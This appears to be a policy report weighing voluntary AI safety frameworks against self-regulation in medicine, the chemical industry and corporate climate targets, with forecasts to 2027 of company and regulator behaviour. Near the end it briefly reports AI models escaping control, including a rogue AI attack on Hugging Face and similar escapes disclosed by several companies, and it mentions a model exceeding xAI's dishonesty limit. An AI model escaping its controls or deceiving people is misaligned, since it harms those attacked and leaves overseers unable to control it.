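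Companies and their audiences may also disagree about how firm a promise was. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky stresses that Anthropic could always revise its policy, but accepts that people easily got the impression that it was binding and that Anthropic is responsible for this. A commenter on the same LessWrong post recalled that Anthropic employees told him, in almost every conversation on the subject, that the policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, lists a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous among those the company abandoned. Outsiders who take a promise to be firmer than the company does will also overestimate how much it protects them.

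### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The chemical industry may be a better comparison than medicine. AI companies are competing firms that have promised to limit the harm they do, and chemical companies made a similar promise in 1989.

An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body, responded to its worsening reputation with Responsible Care, a programme every member had to adopt. It had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them.

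*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how vague the codes were. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could meet it by using less office paper. Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

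King and Lenox could test the programme because US factories must report their toxic emissions to the government. They used reports for 1987 to 1996 from 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the amount they would expect from a facility of that size in the same branch of the industry.

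Firms with higher emissions than expected were more likely to join the programme. After joining, they improved no faster than firms outside it, and perhaps more slowly. From 1990, non-members' yearly emissions cuts were about 11 percentage points larger than before, while members' were only about two points larger. The evidence that members did worse is weaker, because the difference in relative performance was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. They also warn that members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms.

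Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the same ten years, so almost any member could have pointed to real progress since it joined. The comparison with non-members shows that the programme probably wasn't the reason. Nobody has a comparison group like this for AI companies, so their own accounts of progress since 2023 can't show whether their safety commitments caused it.

A later study of accidents was much more favourable to the programme. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) examined 2,963 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a 69% reduction. A second method, which compared members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Even this smaller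 reduction was worth an estimated $180 million a year in avoided losses. Accidents fell while emissions did not, plausibly because an explosion harms the company that owns the plant, while legal emissions mostly harm other people. By that reasoning, AI companies should be most reliable about precautions that also protect their own business, such as guarding their model weights.

The programme eventually added the outside checks its critics wanted. By 2002 the industry said it had replaced the old codes and begun a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member needed an independent certificate. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compares 1,460 facilities before and after that change and finds no statistically significant effect on accidents. Preliminary results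 on pollution from Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) were more favourable. Members' emissions fell relative to those of other plants, but members still polluted more, and the pace of their improvement did not change significantly.

Audits may not solve the problem in AI, because an auditor can only check what the standard requires. Responsible Care mainly required management practices. Gallagher makes the same argument about Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53. She expects it would pass an audit because the company designed it to be easy to pass. By contrast, the student who checked papers at *BMJ Open* asked for eight specific pieces of information and got most of them.

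The American nuclear industry is often cited as a success of self-regulation. After the accident at Three Mile Island, it set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect its plants. Joseph Rees, who wrote a book on the institute, credits it with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox note that it had few members, that regulation limited competition among them, and that a government regulator backed it. The institute twice passed its assessments to the regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. AI also has few companies, but it so far lacks the limits on competition, and its regulators have only begun to use their powers.

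King later generalised from cases like these in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. He thinks effective programmes rely on both clear, impartial checks and pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation.

### Corporate climate targets

Climate targets resemble safety frameworks even more closely, because companies write their own and can drop them. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 firms worldwide that had set targets to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. They took the targets from CDP, the largest collection of companies' climate disclosures, and kept only those that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a firm's direct emissions or of its emissions from purchased energy.

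By the firms' own reports, 633 (61%) met their targets and 88 (8.5%) missed them. The other 320 (31%) stopped reporting on the target and never disclosed the result, though some had replaced it with a more ambitious one for a later year. Jiang and colleagues could work out the result for some of these 320 from their published emissions, and 63% of those would have missed. If that share held for all 320, about 290 firms would have missed their targets in total. That is 28% of the sample, and more than three times the number that reported a miss to CDP.

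Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 firms that missed their targets, and only 26 acknowledged the failure. The press reported three of the 88 failures, all at firms that had acknowledged them. On average, missing a target had no significant effect on a firm's share price, its environmental ratings or the tone of its press coverage, although announcing the target had improved both the ratings and the coverage.

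Shares in FedEx and Kraft Heinz, two of the three firms that reached the news, fell by about 4% and 6% relative to expectations around the time of the articles, and both firms faced environmental proposals from shareholders the next year. Two firms are too few to establish a pattern, but Jiang and colleagues worry that the public may punish honest firms more than firms that let a target disappear. xAI was in a similar position when it published the dishonesty score that put it in breach of its own framework.

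Disclosure laws did not obviously help. In countries with compulsory environmental reporting, 34% of targets disappeared, compared with 22% elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that firms under more pressure may prefer to drop a target rather than miss it in public, though they add that claims of success may be less reliable where no such law exists. SB 53 makes it harder to drop a commitment by requiring reasons for any material change to a framework. It offers less protection if a company moves its more demanding promises into a separate voluntary document, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

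The industrial record mostly resembles the medical one. In both, people gained credit for signing up to a standard, few outsiders checked whether they followed it, and many did not. By their own account, the climate firms kept more of their promises than researchers publishing prediction models did, but they were judging themselves against a single target that they had chosen. Lockdowns in 2020 probably helped some of them too. The climate study also found that for every firm that admitted missing its target, more than three stopped mentioning theirs. The medical studies show little of this because a published checklist does not disappear when an author fails to meet it. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, gives a general reason to expect such behaviour. The whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so each firm is tempted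 to leave the effort to the others.

### The case for voluntary commitments

Voluntary commitments can still be useful, and one good argument for them is speed. Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, and Anthropic published the first safety framework two months later, while California's law did not take effect until January 2026. Supporters who spoke to Transformer also said that promises are more flexible than legislation and let policymakers see prototypes of possible rules at work.

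Flexibility matters because nobody yet knows which rules are right. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues write that lawmakers may entrench bad policies if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and that SB 53 is arguably stronger for not trying.

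Karnofsky gives an example from inside Anthropic, where the company's policy led it to concentrate on preventing the theft of model weights. He now worries that this drew effort away from many small, unglamorous improvements to general security. A law written in 2023 might well have had the same flaw, and would have been harder to correct. He also describes a benefit of publishing. After Anthropic released a report on its safeguards, staff who proposed loosening one would be told that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. Trial registries work in much the same way, because people have to justify departures from the plan. Karnofsky is not a neutral witness, but few outsiders could have observed these effects.

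The defenders' best evidence is that voluntary frameworks did turn into law. Williams and Freund write that 11 other companies adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and that these served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. Shannon Kellogg, a vice-president at Amazon, has made the same claim about the White House commitments. Karnofsky thinks lawmakers find it much easier to require what companies already do than to require something new. That would explain why the laws resemble the frameworks, and also why, by his own account, no government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause.

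The replies mostly accept that promises were a reasonable start. Chris Painter of METR told Transformer that "we're going to need external assessments with teeth", and Grant Fergusson of the digital rights group EPIC saw "the trappings" of responsible development but little follow-through. Gallagher agrees with Ball that policymakers shouldn't write technical standards, but denies that the companies are the only alternative. An expert non-profit overseen by a federal regulator writes American accounting rules, and few people think a company should write the rules its own auditors apply.

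Modest promises may also prevent the laws that defenders hope they will lead to. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments in which they told voters, activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, most of all when every company in the industry took part. Ee and O'Brien wondered, when the White House commitments were new, whether they would help bring about regulation or obstruct it.

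So far, governments have responded differently to AI companies' voluntary commitments. California, New York and the EU have built on them. According to Gallagher, the White House recommended in March 2026 that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. It has since collected another set of voluntary commitments.

In medicine, trial registration went from a recommendation to a rule. CONSORT's call for registration in 2001 may have helped prepare researchers for the journals' rule four years later, but by itself it persuaded very few of them to register their trials. Universities and foundations registered most of their trials only when the journals' deadline arrived.

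## A forecast for each kind of AI safety commitment

Most people guess whether a company will keep a promise by studying its statements, staff and plans. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) contrasts this "inside view" with an "outside view", which starts from how comparable cases turned out. Flyvbjerg and two colleagues developed reference class forecasting, which takes the outside view, while studying how badly planners had predicted demand for public works. In 2005, the American Planning Association endorsed using it alongside planners' usual methods.

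The forecaster picks a class of past cases, starts with the share that succeeded, adjusts it for known differences, and states what result would prove the forecast wrong. Choosing the class is usually the hardest part. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting* (2023), thought Flyvbjerg would advise people to pick several classes and think harder if their statistics conflict.

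Under one US law, sponsors seeking approval for a drug posted results for every trial, while sponsors in general met the deadline for only 41% of trials. AI companies don't need anyone's approval to publish a framework or, in most cases, to release a model, so 41% is the better starting point for forecasting their compliance.

### From a medical effect to an AI forecast

If all 16 White House signatories endorsed a detailed reporting standard such as STREAM, a forecaster might estimate the effect from CONSORT. Trials in journals that endorse CONSORT were 1.81 times as likely as others to report allocation concealment adequately. If 30% of trials in non-endorsing journals report it adequately, then about 54% of trials in endorsing journals do (30% × 1.81).

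Multiplying like this doesn't work when the starting rate is high. Wang and colleagues put the average signatory's score on the White House commitments at 53% in one place and 52% in another. Even the lower figure gives 52% × 1.81 = 94%, which is hard to believe, and a starting rate of 60% would give 109%, which is impossible.

Using odds avoids the problem. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 30% is odds of 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or 0.43, and 54.3% is odds of 1.19. Dividing 1.19 by 0.43 gives an odds ratio of about 2.8. The companies' 52% is odds of 1.08, and multiplying that by 2.8 gives odds of about 3 (0.75 ÷ 0.25), so the forecast is 75%.

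The answer is imprecise because the 99% interval for the relative risk runs from 1.25 to 2.61. Repeating the calculation with those values gives a range of 60% to 90%. The assumed 30% matters less. Starting from 22%, the rate for non-endorsing journals in the full Cochrane review, gives 72%.

The 75% is an illustration, and it is probably too high. The journals that endorsed CONSORT were already more careful than the rest, so endorsement caused only part of the gap. Journals could also reject papers, and nobody has that power over system cards. Allocation concealment had the largest relative risk of the items that reached significance, so using it exaggerates the effect on a typical item. The companies had also already signed the White House commitments, so the 52% includes any benefit from signing.

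Randomised trials avoid the first of these problems. The table shows the same calculation for two such trials. The calculation treats average scores as rates for a single item, which is crude but good enough for a comparison.

| Medical evidence | Without | With | Odds ratio | 52% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal endorses CONSORT (observational, one item) | 30% (assumed) | 54% | 2.8 | 75% |
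| Journal requests a form that nobody checks (randomised, 672 papers) | 36.8% | 39.5% | 1.1 | 55% |
| Trained person checks the paper and writes back (randomised, 24 papers) | 71.3% | 87.5% | 2.8 | 75% |

The first and last rows agree largely by chance, since they measure different things. Still, a company that endorses a standard and grades itself is closest to the middle row. A gain of about three points is therefore the better forecast for a new AI reporting standard, unless someone reads the cards and asks for what is missing.

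### Checking the method against the Seoul deadline

We can test the method by asking whether someone who knew only the medical record could have predicted in May 2024 how many Seoul signatories would publish a safety framework. By December 2025, at most 12 of the 20 (60%) had done so.

The closest medical cases are the rules on posting trial results, which also required people to publish a document by a deadline and which governments barely enforced. In the US, sponsors posted results on time for 41% of trials, and for 64% when late results are included. In Europe, companies had posted results for 68% of trials that were due. The 64% and 68% figures are better guides than 41% because the Seoul count includes frameworks published up to ten months late and the signatories are companies. At those rates, the signatories would publish 13 or 14 frameworks.

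That is close, but it only weakly supports the method, because anyone choosing the reference class today knows the outcome. Another class would have given a worse forecast. Universities and foundations registered very few trials before journals required it, so using them would have suggested that hardly any company would publish.

Twenty companies are also too few to separate good forecasts from mediocre ones. If each company independently had a 41% chance of publishing, 12 or more would publish about 7% of the time. With a 68% chance, 12 or fewer would publish about 29% of the time. A result of 12 is therefore somewhat surprising at 41% and unremarkable at 68%.

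Forecasting what the frameworks contained would have been harder. METR checked the 12 published frameworks for nine common elements and found about 82% of the possible total. The researchers who graded the same companies' frameworks on 65 stricter criteria gave a median score of 18%. A prediction that companies would meet "40% of the standard" could have looked far too low by METR's count or far too high by the stricter criteria, so a forecast about disclosure has to specify the rubric.

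### Forecasts that other people have published

Forecasters have mostly asked about dramatic events. One question on Metaculus, a site that combines many people's predictions, was whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce a pause in all training runs above a certain size, for safety reasons, before 2026. The forecast was 4% in *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* and later 0.1%, as listed beside *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023). Some of the fall reflects the approaching deadline. The forecast for the joint statement, in which companies would commit to constrain their AI's capabilities, was 0.5%.

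The outlook for outside testing looks less certain. On Metaculus, 49 forecasters gave a 60% chance that at least one frontier model will be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation of dangerous capabilities (sandman, 2025, *Will any frontier model be released in 2029 without a third-party evaluation*). One such release would be enough, so the forecast is compatible with most models being tested.

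Vague promises make poor forecasting questions. Metaculus asked whether top institutions participating in the UK's global AI Safety Summit would make "concrete and meaningful commitments". The question resolved as No, but that answer depends largely on what "meaningful" means.

*Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to write a forecasting question about companies reneging on their safety frameworks, which was difficult because so much of the frameworks' wording was vague. In its policy, for instance, Anthropic promised security that would make non-state attackers "unlikely" to steal a model's weights, but didn't specify how unlikely or who would judge.

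The author solved this by counting only what a framework says a company "will", "shall" or "commits to" do, and reading it as leniently as possible. A company reneges if it formally retracts or weakens such a commitment, or if there is credible evidence that it failed to carry it out. Comparing documents can settle whether a company weakened a promise. The test combines rewriting a promise with breaking one, but companies rewrite promises far more often than they admit to breaking them, so the forecasts below treat the two separately.

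### Forecasts to the end of 2027

The probabilities in the table are this report's own estimates as of 5 December 2026. They start from the rates in the medical, industrial and AI cases, but the adjustments to those rates are informed guesses. "The five" are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

| By 31 December 2027 | Probability | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the five has a safety framework on its website | 90–97% | The websites on that date |
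| At least two Seoul signatories without a framework in December 2025 have published one | 35–60% | A count by METR's rules |
| At least 90% of the five's new models in 2027 had a system card on launch day | 60–80% | Launch dates and archived copies of the cards |
| At least seven of the 13 companies in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index report the results of risk tests at release | 40–60% | The next index, or anyone applying the 2025 criteria |
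| At least four of those 13 publish the code and prompts needed to repeat their risk tests | 3–10% | The same |
| At least one of the five has weakened or removed a threshold or a required safeguard during 2027 | 85–95% | Comparison of the year's framework versions |
| At least one of the five has admitted releasing a model in 2027 without a safeguard its framework required | 3–8% | The company's own statement |
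| At least one of the five has stopped training its most capable models for three months or more, citing its framework | 1–4% | The company's own statement |
| California has sued a company under SB 53 | 25–40% | Court filings |
| A company has paid, or a court has ordered it to pay, an SB 53 penalty | 8–15% | Court records or a published settlement |

**Publishing frameworks.** Anyone can see when a framework is missing, and California can fine a large developer that doesn't have one, so the five will almost certainly keep theirs online. The other signatories are harder to predict. The number of frameworks seems to have stalled at 12, and the remaining companies have already missed the deadline. If each of eight companies has a 20% chance of publishing within two years, the chance that at least two do is about 50%. It falls to 34% if each company's chance is 15%, and rises to 63% if it is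 25%. The EU's code may lead some of them to write a framework, but they could give it to the AI Office without publishing it in full.

**System cards on time.** Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was weeks late and OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, but both releases came before SB 53 required a report by launch day. Most clinical trial results missed the deadline in US law, but system cards should be on time much more often because reporters notice a missing one within days and companies already have staff working on the documents before a launch. The forecast covers only models released under a new name or version number. Counting updates such as the one to Deep Think would lower the probability, since companies decide which updates are substantial.

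**The hard items.** Only four of the 13 companies reported risk test results at release in 2025, and in the White House study, five of 16 reported safety evaluations. SB 53 now requires large developers to summarise the results of their risk assessments when they release a model. If this leads Google, Meta and xAI all to earn the point for reporting results, and the original four keep it, the total will reach seven. The chance of this is about even, because a brief summary may satisfy the law but not the scorers.

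No law requires companies to publish the code and prompts for their risk tests, and only one of the 13 did so in 2025. Companies also have a fair reason to withhold some of them, since a good test for weapons knowledge can also be used as a guide. In medicine, too, authors tended to leave out what an outsider would need to check the work.

**Keeping thresholds or rewriting them.** At least one of the five companies will probably weaken a threshold or safeguard in the next year. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026 and redefined its research threshold twice after February. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August. A change counts as weakening even if the company has a good reason for it. Anthropic's July clarification that a steady pace of progress would not meet its research threshold would count, because it narrowed what the threshold covers.

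Admissions will be much rarer. Among the firms with climate targets, 8.5% reported a miss and 31% went silent. AI companies have even less reason to admit a violation, because breaking a framework can now bring a fine. xAI never directly acknowledged exceeding its limit on dishonesty, and OpenAI blamed ambiguous wording. The table leaves out accusations from watchdogs because they are close to certain.

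A long pause that a company attributes to its own framework is even less likely. Karnofsky does not expect one from any company, and Anthropic has removed the rule that might have forced one. The probability given here is higher than the last Metaculus figure, mainly because 2026 brought serious incidents and much more public talk of slowing down. Anthropic's planned framework on the pace of development could also create a new trigger for a pause.

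The estimated chance of a first penalty under SB 53 is about 5% a year, based on the nearest precedent, the US law on reporting clinical trial results. The FDA had fined nobody under that law in 19 years. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, gives a 1 ÷ (n + 2) chance of a fine in the next year after n years without one. With n = 19, that is 1 in 21.

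California's figure should be higher because its attorney general moves faster. By Xinhua's dates, Bonta sued OpenAI less than seven weeks after serving his subpoena. The state is also gaining expertise, since one of the researchers who worked with Ziosi and colleagues on how to implement SB 53 has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

But a lawsuit over AI safety doesn't have to rely on SB 53, as the one against OpenAI shows. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack on Hugging Face fell below the law's reporting threshold. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI, and none of them triggered the law either, according to Constantin. OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training, which would cover such cases. An ordinary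 bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028, too late to affect these forecasts.

The size of the fine also gives the state little reason to sue. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* bases the penalty on the severity of the violation and caps it at $1 million. The easiest violation to prove would be a missing document, which a company can fix within a week of the state writing to it. The FDA has handled missing trial results in roughly this way, and such cases end without a penalty. A contested case filed in 2027 would probably not finish that year, so a payment by December would most likely come from a settlement, perhaps as part of the existing suit against OpenAI.

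The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 requires both the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services to produce annual reports from 1 January 2027, so new evidence should arrive early that year. If the first report on incidents lists almost none after a year in which several companies disclosed escapes, either the law's definitions are too narrow or companies are not reporting. Only a failure to report would make a penalty more likely.

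A single outcome can't refute a forecast of 70%, but ten outcomes together can show that a set of forecasts was poor. Going by the midpoints of the ranges, about four of the ten events should happen. A stricter check is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between each probability (as a fraction) and the result, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. If the midpoints here are about right, they should score around 0.13. A score above 0.25 would mean they were worse than saying 50% to everything.

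Some forecast errors would be more informative than others. If four companies publish the code and prompts for their risk tests without being required to, medicine was too pessimistic a guide to voluntary disclosure. If system cards are often late despite the new legal deadline, the deadline had little effect without a regulator willing to enforce it, much as happened with clinical trial results.
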